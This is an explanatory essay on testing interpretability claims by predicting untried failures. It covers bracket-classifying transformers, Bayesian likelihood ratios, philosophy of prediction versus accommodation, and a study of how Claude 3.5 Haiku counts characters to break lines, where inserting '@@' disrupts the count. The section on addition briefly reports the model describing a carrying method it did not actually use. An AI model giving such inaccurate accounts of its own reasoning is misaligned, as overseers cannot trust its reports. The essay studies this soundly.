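# Predicting an untested failure as a test of whether an AI model is understood

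## What is the difference between explaining a mechanism and describing behaviour?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers train a network by running a program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are correct. They don't write the rules the network follows, so interpretability researchers try to recover some of them. Other people then need a way to check the rules that researchers claim to have found.

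One demanding test of a claimed rule about a network is to use it to predict an error on untried inputs, then run those inputs. If the prediction is correct, how much that proves depends on what the rule describes. It may describe the network's inner workings, or it may only summarise the network's behaviour so far, and a good summary is easy to mistake for an explanation.

### The parts of a language model

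Most of this research is about transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and outputs one token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network revises in turn. "Internal activity" means these numbers. They change with each input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

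Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe two types of layer, one that processes information at a single position in the text and another, the attention layer, that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves its own selection of information from earlier positions to later ones.

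*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. The first head records at each position which token came just before it. The second, in a later layer, uses those records to find where the current token appeared earlier and copies the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair makes "sat" more likely. The pair also works on random tokens, so memorised phrases cannot fully explain what it does.

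Researchers use the term "circuit" for a small set of components that together carry out a task. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a circuit more strictly, as a part of the network consisting of features and the weights that connect them. It defines a feature as the smallest unit of internal activity that represents something.

A pattern in a head's activity does not show that the model needs the head, so researchers test this by ablation. They remove the head, or replace its output with something uninformative such as an average, and run the model again. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times in a study of 34 transformers. Such interventions test an explanation's causal faithfulness, the degree to which it names the parts that produce the behaviour. A probe is a weaker tool. It is a simple classifier that learns to read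 a property, such as a noun's grammatical number, from the model's internal activity. Bereska and Gavves point out that a successful probe shows what information is present, but not whether or how the model uses it.

### Two accounts of one sum

A behavioural description states what a model does on which inputs, and anyone can write one without looking inside the model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, one such description might be "given two two-digit numbers to add, it outputs their sum." Anyone can check this just by typing in sums.

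Explaining a mechanism means saying which internal parts compute what, and how this produces the output. Lindsey and colleagues traced the mechanism a model uses to add 36 and 59. Some features respond to the rough size of the numbers, and together they give an estimate near 92. Others respond only to the last digits, 6 and 9, and give a sum ending in 5. The model combines these two parallel paths to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

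Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for lay readers, lists two other ways the model could have reached 95: by memorising a huge table of sums, or by using the longhand method children learn at school. Either would give the same answer, so we cannot tell from the answer alone which method the model used. Asking the model does not help, because its reply is also behaviour. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match what they saw inside the model.

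Knowing the mechanism reveals links between behaviours that look unrelated from outside. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. Someone who had only tested sums would have had no reason to look at citations. In one citation, the model had to supply the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, counting from 1959, and the feature contributed to the answer 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998.

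This account of the mechanism is partial, as nearly all such accounts are in practice. Lindsey and colleagues drew it from a substitute network that imitates the original imperfectly, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The difference still matters. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. A benchmark score summarises past behaviour, so it can miss the shortcut, which becomes apparent when the inputs change.

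### Two rules for brackets

Inputs are in-distribution when they resemble a model's training data or the inputs on which somebody studied it, and out-of-distribution when they differ from these systematically. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings of brackets, because this simple setting shows how much about a model's out-of-distribution behaviour can remain undetermined by its in-distribution behaviour.

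Suppose a model must label each string True or False. Under an equal-count rule, the label is True if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under a nesting rule, closing brackets must also never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols. Both rules require the running balance *o*(*j*) − *c*(*j*) to be zero at the end of the string, and the nesting rule also requires that it never fall below zero.

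| String | Running balance | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | training |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | True | True | training |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False | training |
| `))()` | −1, −2, −1, −2 | False | False | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | new input only |

Li and colleagues chose 200,000 different training strings, each of which satisfies both conditions or fails both. A model that labels them all correctly may be following either rule. Another 200,000 strings of the same kind would not show which, since the two rules agree on all of them. If the designers wanted a checker of proper nesting and got a counter instead, it would wrongly accept `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

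The two rules disagree on many strings. Of the 184,756 strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets, only 16,796 nest properly, and the rules give opposite labels to the other 167,960. With *m* brackets of each kind, the properly nested share is 1/(*m* + 1), so it shrinks as the strings get longer. A model can therefore label every training string correctly and still mislabel most equal-count strings.

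A model could also fit all the training strings with a third rule, which checks that the counts match and that the first bracket is an opening one. This rule gives True for `())(`, as plain counting does, but False for `))((`. A test on `())(` alone would therefore distinguish a nesting model from a counting one, but it wouldn't establish exactly which rule a model that answers True is using.

Examining the model's internals might help show which rule it uses. The equal-count rule needs only the two totals, while the nesting rule needs the balance at every position. If a head's activity marks the positions where the balance is below zero, that is some reason to expect the model to follow the nesting rule and label `())(` False. Such positions already occur in training strings like `))()`, so a researcher can search for the head without showing the model any string on which the two rules disagree.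 Finding it would not settle the question, because a model can carry information that it does not use.

### Source and evidence

Comparing a mechanism with a behavioural description mixes two differences that need not occur together. The first is whether a claim comes from looking inside the model or from watching what it does. The second is whether the claim was fitted to its evidence or predicted it. A claim is fitted if its makers built or adjusted it to match the observations they offer as support, which philosophers call accommodation. A novel prediction is a consequence of the claim that played no part in building it and is tested afterwards. The bracket model can illustrate all four combinations.

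| Source of the claim | Fitted | Tested by a novel prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Internals | A researcher finds a head that marks negative balances in training strings and reports that the model checks nesting. | From the same head, the researcher forecasts that the model will label `())(` False, and then runs it. |
| Behaviour | A tester sees correct labels on the training strings and reports that the model recognises balanced brackets. | A tester notices that the model's few errors fall on the longest strings, forecasts more errors on longer ones, and then runs them. |

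Patterns in a model's behaviour can yield risky predictions, and an explanation of its internals can be fitted to existing results just as much as a summary of test scores can. People tend to compare the two unfairly, setting an internal explanation backed by a prediction against a behavioural description that only summarises scores.

Lee and colleagues use a thought experiment about translation to show how two explanations of a neuron can fit the same data. A model translates English into Spanish, where it must give "the doctor" a grammatical gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron's activity makes the output masculine. An investigator could label it the "doctor" neuron and conclude that the model infers gender from profession, which would be a bias. The label "male" fits equally well, and in that case the neuron merely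 expresses the person's gender. Every training sentence supports both labels, so telling them apart requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job. The ambiguity is the same as in the bracket puzzle, except that it remains even after the investigator has looked inside the model.

Lee and colleagues cite a real case similar to the thought experiment. Researchers used chat-formatted text to identify an internal feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

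An explanation of errors can also be fitted to errors already observed. *Failure by Interference*, a study of language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, traces their mistakes with balanced brackets to unreliable components that overshadow reliable ones. This explanation draws on the models' internals and is more informative than a list of wrong answers, but it came after the errors were known. Such an explanation may be true, but it has not yet been tested against a result that could show it to be wrong, so a successful prediction can add evidence for it.

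The same researchers also strengthened the reliable components, and the models' performance improved substantially. This tested the explanation, but in a different way from trying a new kind of string.

### Changing the model and changing the input

A claim about a mechanism can yield novel predictions about two kinds of test. In an intervention, a researcher alters the model and usually keeps the input the same. In the other kind, the researcher gives the unaltered model a new input. Success at predicting the results of one kind does not guarantee success at predicting the other.

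Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They found features for Texas that were active on the way to the answer, which suggests the model hadn't only memorised the sentence, though they also found some shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If the Texas step matters, replacing it should change the capital. The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento".

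The swap is good evidence that the Texas step influences the answer to the Dallas prompt. The unaltered model also answers "Sacramento" when asked about Oakland, but that shows only that it can handle another city, which a model with a large enough memory could also do. The Oakland question is a weak test of the mechanism because someone who had never heard of the Texas step would have predicted the same answer. A new input tests a mechanism well only when other explanations lead to a different prediction, as the two bracket rules do for `())(`.

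Interventions can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groupings of their features before measuring any effects, so they could not rename a feature to suit the result. They also warn that some effects match their diagram automatically. Their technique holds activity at set values up to a chosen layer, which forces effects on features before that layer to match the diagram's direct effects. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

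Li and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often predict the effects of interventions but rarely predict outputs on unseen inputs, which is what users need. Engineers specify the conditions under which an instrument may fail, and people who rely on a language model would like the same information about the questions it will be asked. Interventions on familiar text do not reliably show how a model will behave on new text. In the bracket models, making every head spread its attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had substantial effects on the strings where the rules give different answers. A researcher who ablates components only on familiar inputs can therefore misjudge which components matter on new inputs.

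## Why does a successful prediction count for more than a good fit?

If a researcher adjusts an explanation until it matches a set of results, the match is weak evidence, because the same effort would often have made a wrong explanation match too. A novel prediction that comes true seems to be stronger evidence, but philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it is, mostly using examples from physics and astronomy.

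The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to a disagreement over whether to believe in unobservable things because they would explain what people observe. Critics pointed out that people who reasoned this way could always adjust a hypothesis to fit more data. William Whewell and John Herschel replied that some hypotheses also predict phenomena that nobody has seen yet. Whewell held that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising phenomenon by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed the ignorant but should count for little with scientific thinkers.

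### Risky predictions

In *Science as Falsification*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1963) recalls that he began asking in autumn 1919 when a theory should rank as scientific. That May, two British expeditions had photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse to test Einstein's general theory of relativity. The theory implied that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), about twice the Newtonian figure. A different measurement would have counted against the theory. Popper contrasted this with Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history, whose supporters seemed able to explain any event once it had happened.

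Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one where people without the theory would have expected an outcome incompatible with it. The prediction "This chatbot will make a mistake somewhere in the next thousand long prompts" carries almost no risk, since anyone who has used a chatbot would agree with it.

Popper accepted David Hume's argument that evidence cannot make a theory probable, and he said only that we may tentatively accept theories that survive risky tests. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, think a successful prediction can make a theory more probable. They can also calculate how much the increase depends on the riskiness of the test.

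### Working out the odds

For two competing hypotheses, Bayes' rule is:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result under the first hypothesis ÷ probability of the result under the second)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For example, suppose a researcher examines the bracket model's internals and claims to have found a counting mechanism, which should wrongly accept the untried string `())(`. The rival hypothesis is that the model checks nesting, as its designers intended.

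Suppose the counting mechanism would produce this failure with probability 0.9, allowing for some noise, and a nesting checker would produce it with probability 0.05. Each would do well on the training strings with probability 0.95.

| Observation | Probability under the mechanism | Probability under the rival | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good score on the training strings | 0.95 | 0.95 | none |
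| Predicted failure occurs | 0.9 | 0.05 | multiplied by 18 |
| Predicted failure does not occur | 0.1 | 0.95 | divided by 9.5 |
| Predicted failure occurs, but the rival also made it likely | 0.9 | 0.8 | multiplied by 1.125 |

Someone who began with even odds and saw the failure would give the counting mechanism odds of 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. The good score on the training strings does not change the odds, however many strings there are, as long as both hypotheses make that score equally likely.

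The last row uses a different rival, a sceptic who has no view about counting or nesting but has noticed that small models with narrow training often mislabel unfamiliar strings. He gives the failure a probability of 0.8. When it occurs, even odds move only to 1.125 to 1, or about 53 per cent. The researcher's probability was 0.9 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the rival forecast, which is what someone without the proposed mechanism would have predicted for the same test. A report that a prediction came true therefore gives only one of the two probabilities in the ratio.

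We can overstate the ratio by comparing the counting mechanism only with a rival that makes the failure unlikely. The rule that checks only the counts and the first bracket also accepts `())(`. Suppose we think that if the model is not a pure counter, it has an 80 per cent chance of checking nesting and a 20 per cent chance of following this other rule. The probability of the failure without the counting mechanism is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, and the likelihood ratio drops from 18 to about 4.

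The starting odds matter as well. If a researcher picks one circuit from a hundred equally plausible ones, the odds begin at 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 18 gives the circuit a probability of about 15 per cent, and a second, independent success of the same strength would raise this to about 77 per cent. Nobody knows the right starting odds for a proposed circuit. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, mentions that science in general also lacks information about how often proposed theories are true.

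### Overfitting and lucky fits

Old data often fail to separate two hypotheses because the supporters of each have made sure that it fits the data. Fitting a curve to a few points shows the problem. Suppose *y* really equals *x*, and someone measures *y* at six values of *x* with errors between 0.1 and 0.3. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height. A fifth-degree curve, which uses powers of *x* up to *x*⁵, has six, so it can pass through all six points exactly.

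| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured *y* | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.9 | not yet measured |
| Best straight line | 1.06 | 2.03 | 3.01 | 3.99 | 4.97 | 5.94 | 6.92 |
| Fifth-degree curve | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.9 | −5.6 |

The line misses each of the first six points, by as much as 0.33, but comes close to the true value of 7 at the next one. The curve passes through all six exactly but gives −5.6 at the next point. It has overfitted the data, which means it has matched the measurement errors as well as the underlying pattern. *Model Selection* points out that one can always fit a set of data better by giving up simplicity.

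The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for this. He estimated how accurate a type of curve would be on new data by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the old data, then subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, the fifth-degree curve's perfect fit raises its score by about 2.2 relative to the line's, but its four extra parameters lower it by 4. The line therefore scores better, and we can calculate this without measuring the seventh point.

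Hitchcock and Sober (2004) base their account on this idea in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when its users fail to guard against overfitting. On this view, someone who fits a straight line to all six points has done nothing wrong.

Counting parameters is an incomplete safeguard, though, and it can be too strict. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still does well on new data, contrary to what many statisticians would expect. A model that fits perfectly may therefore predict well or terribly, and it has to be tested on new data to find out which.

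People can also get a misleading fit from simple hypotheses if they try enough of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance.

In research on language models, a feature can match a model's past errors by chance. Suppose a model gets some of ten prompts wrong, and a researcher looks for an internal feature that is active on exactly the ones it got wrong. A feature that is unrelated to the errors, and is active on each prompt with probability one half, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. If the researcher tests 1,000 independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 62 per cent.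 But a feature that matched by chance still has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of correctly sorting ten new prompts.

### What has to be new

If a prediction earns credit for being new, we need to say what "new" means. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, distinguishes three meanings. A fact has temporal novelty if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. It has use-novelty if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. It has theoretical novelty if no available rival theory predicts it, or if a rival predicts the opposite.

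Evidence can be known before a theory is proposed and still play no part in constructing it, as happened with Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves around the Sun slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years when Einstein published general relativity in 1915, so it had no temporal novelty. But the new theory gave the right figure, and according to Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, the details of Mercury's orbit had played no role in its construction. Most physicists and philosophers regard this as strong evidence for the theory. Worrall uses the case to argue that the order in which theory and evidence appear is irrelevant in itself, and that what matters is whether the theorist needed the evidence to construct the theory.

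He explains this with the wavelength of light. In the nineteenth century, physicists who accepted that light is a wave still had to find the wavelength of each colour. They could shine light of one colour through two narrow slits onto a screen and measure the pattern of bright and dark fringes. If *d* is the distance between the slits, *D* the distance to the screen, and *X* the distance from the central fringe to the next, then the wavelength is

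λ = *dX* / √(*X*² + *D*²)

For yellow sodium light, with slits 0.1 millimetres apart and a screen one metre away, the fringe spacing *X* is about 5.9 millimetres, which makes the wavelength about 0.00059 millimetres. If light is a wave, the measurement is excellent evidence for this wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support. The measurement is hardly any evidence that light is a wave, though, since the physicist would have accepted whatever wavelength came out. Once the wavelength is fixed, the wave theory implies that slits half as far apart will give fringes about 11.8 millimetres apart, and the physicist has nothing left to adjust if the result is different.

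An interpretability researcher may be in the same position as the physicist measuring λ. Suppose she assumes that one attention head tracks the bracket balance, and picks the head whose activity matches the balance most closely. Her data are a good reason to choose that head if some head does track the balance. They are much weaker evidence that any head does, because one head would match best even if none tracked it.

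Worrall's more extreme example is a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC. When shown a fossil, the creationist adds that God must have put bone-like shapes in the rocks. The theory fits the entire fossil record because the creationist uses each new fossil to fill in another detail of the creation. Each fossil supports the detailed version for someone who already believes the general theory, but gives nobody else a reason to believe it.

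The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that use-novelty makes evidence depend on how a scientist reached the theory. If two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, the same fact could support it for one and not the other. Worrall's mature view avoids this because its test is whether anyone would need the fact to arrive at the theory, regardless of what a particular scientist did.

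### The case against giving credit for prediction

In his treatise on probability, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for believing it, and Keynes thought that this reason, rather than the successful prediction, made the hypothesis more credible. He argued that a hypothesis that is only a guess gains no support from having come before the evidence.

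The Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson developed this position. One of his examples is an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and then proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion in the sample. She built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well. So evidence can support a theory built to fit it.

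Howson also explains why prediction can look better than accommodation even if it doesn't matter when the result became known. Suppose two general theories each have a probability of 0.2. The first implies a certain result. The second has an adjustable parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives the result. After the result comes in, a supporter of the second theory sets the parameter to that value, and both theories now fit. But the adjusted version had a probability of only 0.02 to begin with, so the first theory is ten times as probable. This difference comes from the second theory's flexibility, and it would be the same if everyone had known the result for a century.

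The bracket calculation is consistent with Howson's view on this point. If the training strings had given a likelihood ratio of 18, they would have multiplied the odds by 18 whether the researcher ran them before or after forming her hypothesis.

Old results, however, pose a practical difficulty, because someone who already knows a result gives it a probability of 1, and it can then no longer change her mind about anything. Howson proposes asking what probability she would have given the result if she had not known it, but Worrall finds that question extremely hard to make sense of. If nobody has run the test yet, both sides can write down their probabilities in advance.

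Most philosophers who defend prediction now accept part of the objection. They hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit of the theory, though they disagree about what that merit is. Peter Lipton argues that a theorist who predicts a result has had no opportunity to fudge the theory to fit it. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A theorist may honestly think such a repair is natural, so other people have reason to care whether he needed one.

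Maher (1988) argues in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* that successful prediction is a sign of a competent predictor. He imagines one person who watches 99 coin tosses with no apparent pattern, recites the results, and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Almost everyone would bet on heads only in the second case. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person is far more likely to have some reliable method.

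Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. In this version, the person who only watched the tosses seems as trustworthy about the hundredth as the person who predicted them, since anyone can see the pattern. Lange concluded that prediction matters only when we cannot otherwise tell whether a hypothesis is coherent or is a list of unconnected facts. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher's account, properly understood, is a less well formulated version of his own and gives no real role to timing.

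Hitchcock and Sober reach a similar conclusion with two imaginary scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. Who predicted what makes no difference if we can examine both theories and calculate their Akaike scores. But if we cannot see the theories, or do not know how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think she has not overfitted. Readers of an interpretability paper can rarely tell how many heads, prompts and labels the researchers tried before settling on an explanation, so a successful prediction often gives them extra evidence.

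### Severe tests

Mayo thinks data support a hypothesis when it has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. She thinks both sides have focused on the wrong thing. Novelty and severity often go together, but each can occur without the other.

She begins with the bombing of the World Trade Center in New York in February 1993. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, all of them after the first news reports. Their claims fitted the known facts but deserved little credence, because a false claim would have fitted just as well. Investigators also built their hypothesis from evidence they already had. An identification number on a piece of the truck that had carried the bomb led them to the man who had rented it. But the number would have been very unlikely to point to his rental if he had had nothing to do with the truck.

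Calculating an average is the clearest case of a severe test without novelty. Mayo adds up her students' scores on a college entrance examination, divides by the number of students, and concludes that the average is 1121. This method was certain to produce a conclusion that fit the scores, whatever they were, but the test is still severe because a wrong average would not fit. Ronald Giere had argued that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it because they had no chance of refuting it. Mayo replies that he confused the certainty that a hypothesis will be made to fit the facts with the certainty that it will fit them whether or not it is true.

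This exception applies to very small problems in interpretability. There are only sixteen strings of four brackets, so a researcher can run a model on all of them and report how it behaves on that set without predicting anything.

A test can also be novel without being severe. An experimenter who knows what a theory predicts may unintentionally read an ambiguous result in its favour, so Mayo sees as much room for error in reporting new results as in fitting a theory to old ones. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén even argues that fitting a theory to old results has an advantage here, because nobody could have manipulated the data to agree with a theory that did not yet exist. Someone looking for a predicted failure in a chatbot can reword the prompt until the chatbot fails. The failure would be new and the prediction would have come true, but a false theory would probably have passed the same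 test.

The eclipse measurements of 1919 raised a related problem. Two sets of photographs agreed with Einstein's prediction, while another set, taken in Brazil, did not. The astronomers discarded the unfavourable set because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror in the instrument. This looks like the kind of excuse Popper warned against, since they thought of it after seeing the result. Mayo argues that discarding the set was legitimate because the evidence of damage was good. Robert Hudson has questioned whether the evidence was as good as she says.

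### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was departing from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently assumed that Newton was right and calculated what unseen planet would explain the discrepancy. They chose the planet's mass and orbit to fit Uranus's motion, so that fit gave only conditional support. But the calculation also implied that a telescope pointed at a particular part of the sky would show a planet. In September 1846, Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given.

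The rival forecast for this test was very poor. The planets all stay close to a single circle around the sky, so someone who knew another planet existed and guessed its position along that circle at random would have come within a degree of it about once in 180 attempts. Worrall considers the discovery one of the most impressive confirmations in the history of science.

Part of the reasoning behind Le Verrier's successful prediction of Neptune was still wrong. He calculated that the planet was about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but Neptune is about 30 times as far. The error happened to make little difference to the planet's direction in the 1840s. Philosophers who doubt that predictive success shows a theory is true, rather than just useful, cite the false assumptions behind this prediction as evidence. Finding Neptune did not show which of Le Verrier's assumptions had made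 the prediction succeed.

Le Verrier later used the same method on Mercury. In 1859 he reported that its perihelion was advancing by about 38 arcseconds per century more than the known planets could explain (the modern figure is 43), and he proposed that an undiscovered planet, or a group of smaller bodies, orbited closer to the Sun. A French country doctor soon reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, including during total eclipses, when the sky near the Sun is dark enough to show a planet. A few thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting, and there is no such planet.

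General relativity and Le Verrier's hypothetical planet Vulcan both fit an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that was already known. Le Verrier could make Vulcan fit by choosing its mass and distance. General relativity accounts for the whole 43 arcseconds per century without an extra planet, and it has no values left to adjust once the Sun's mass and Mercury's orbit are known.

The discovery of Neptune was strong evidence that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and good evidence that Newton's laws hold in the outer solar system. The discovery did not test those laws close to the Sun, where they turned out to be slightly wrong. A correct prediction about a bracket model is limited in the same way. If the model accepts `())(`, as the counting mechanism implies, that is evidence about how it handles short strings, but it might handle strings of two hundred brackets differently.

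## Have researchers predicted an untested failure from a model's internals?

Researchers have predicted an untested failure from a model's internals at least once. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line of text. Their account suggested that a particular pair of characters would disrupt the decision, and when they tried the pair, it did. Clear cases like this are hard to find. In several that look similar, researchers were explaining failures that somebody had already seen.

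### Ending a line in the right place

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such text, a model has to output a newline token when the next word would run past the limit. The model can't see the right-hand margin as a person can, because its input is only a sequence of token numbers, without character counts.

Gurnee and colleagues made test passages by replacing the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku put newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

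Gurnee and colleagues' main example is text wrapped at a maximum of 50 characters per line. The last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". The line is 42 characters long, which leaves 8, but "aluminum" needs 9 with the space before it, so a newline has to come first. They pair this passage with one about element 50, where the next word is "tin", which fits because it needs only 4 characters. To get both right, the model has to combine the length of the line so far, the maximum width, and the length of a word it has not yet output.

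### Counting the characters

The numbers that represent each token at the start of the network contain information about the token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer use this information to estimate how many characters have passed since the last newline.

Each of these heads attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that attends to the newline for four tokens pushes the estimate of the line's length towards 16 characters during those tokens. If it then spreads its attention over eight tokens and none of it reaches the newline, the line must be at least twelve tokens long, and the head pushes the estimate towards 48. It also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

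One attention head gives a crude estimate of the character count, but the heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points, so adding their outputs gives a much finer estimate. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues concentrated on attention because it affects the count about four times as much as the other type of layer.

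The researchers averaged the model's internal activity at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a curve, so the model does not hold the count as a single number that grows along the line. The curve twists through about six dimensions and looks like a spring when they plot three of them. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of it. For example, one is active when the line is roughly 35 to 55 characters long, and another from 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to place cells, the neurons in a mouse's brain that are active when the animal is in a particular spot.

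They tested this part of the account with interventions. Ablating the directions that contain the curve had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. They also replaced the activity for a count of 42 in the aluminum passage with the average activity for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

### Comparing the count with the width

When a line ends, the model records the line's width at the newline token, on a similar curve and using a partly different set of heads. Other heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count.

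An attention head converts the current position into a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier position into another list called a key. It gives the most attention to the position whose key best matches the query. In a boundary head, the query carries the current count and the key at the newline carries the width. A simplified version in two dimensions shows how the comparison works. Put each count *i* on a circle at angle *iθ*, and each width *k* at angle *kθ*. If the head turns every count through an extra angle *εθ*, the match between them is

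cos((*k* − *i* − *ε*)*θ*)

This is largest when *k* − *i* = *ε*, that is, when *ε* characters remain. Only the difference between width and count matters, so the same head works for lines of any width. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, their product would keep growing along the line, with no peak near the end.

A single boundary head can't always distinguish between different numbers of characters left. One that the researchers studied has about the same output with 5 left as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different offset, and their summed output differs between such cases. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others. This was also a novel prediction, but it was about the model's parts rather than its mistakes.

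### Deciding whether the word fits

Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text this boundary had an AUC-ROC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a random place where the line should break above a random place where it should not 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors occur because the model predicted the wrong next word.

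Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that take more than one token. They think the final decision also involves something they could not see.

### Looking for an illusion

All this evidence concerned line breaks that the model normally gets right. The researchers then asked whether they could use the mechanism to build something like a visual illusion, such as the one in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

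They began by checking what else the important counting heads do in a wider range of text. Some heads that usually attend from a newline back to the previous newline sometimes attended to the string `@@` instead. This string appears in git diffs, which list the changes made to a file of code. A line in a diff may start with `@@-14,30 +31,24 @@`, where the numbers give the position of the change, and then continue with code. In such a line, it could make sense to start counting from the marker and ignore what comes before it.

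So this is not a mistake in a diff. But if the heads also respond to `@@` in ordinary prose, the marker should disturb the count when there is no reason to restart it. The researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the lines. The model had given the newline a probability of 0.79 in the original passage. The insertion disrupted that prediction, and the heads that had attended to the previous newline now also attended to `@@`.

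To test whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect as `@@`, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Half of them repeated one character, as `@@` does, but repetition made no clear difference. Most strings had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the most likely next token. A few were much more disruptive, and most of those look like code or punctuation that separates pieces of text. Besides `@@`, the researchers list `>>`, `}}`, `||`, `;|`, a pair of backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma.

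They also measured how much of the counting heads' attention each string drew. Strings that drew more tended to have a larger effect on the newline.

The illusion also appeared in a task where the model had to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. If the text after the `@@` was longer than the alternative, the model picked the alternative as shorter. This fits the idea that the count restarts at the marker. Changing the order of the options did not remove the effect.

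### How good a test was it?

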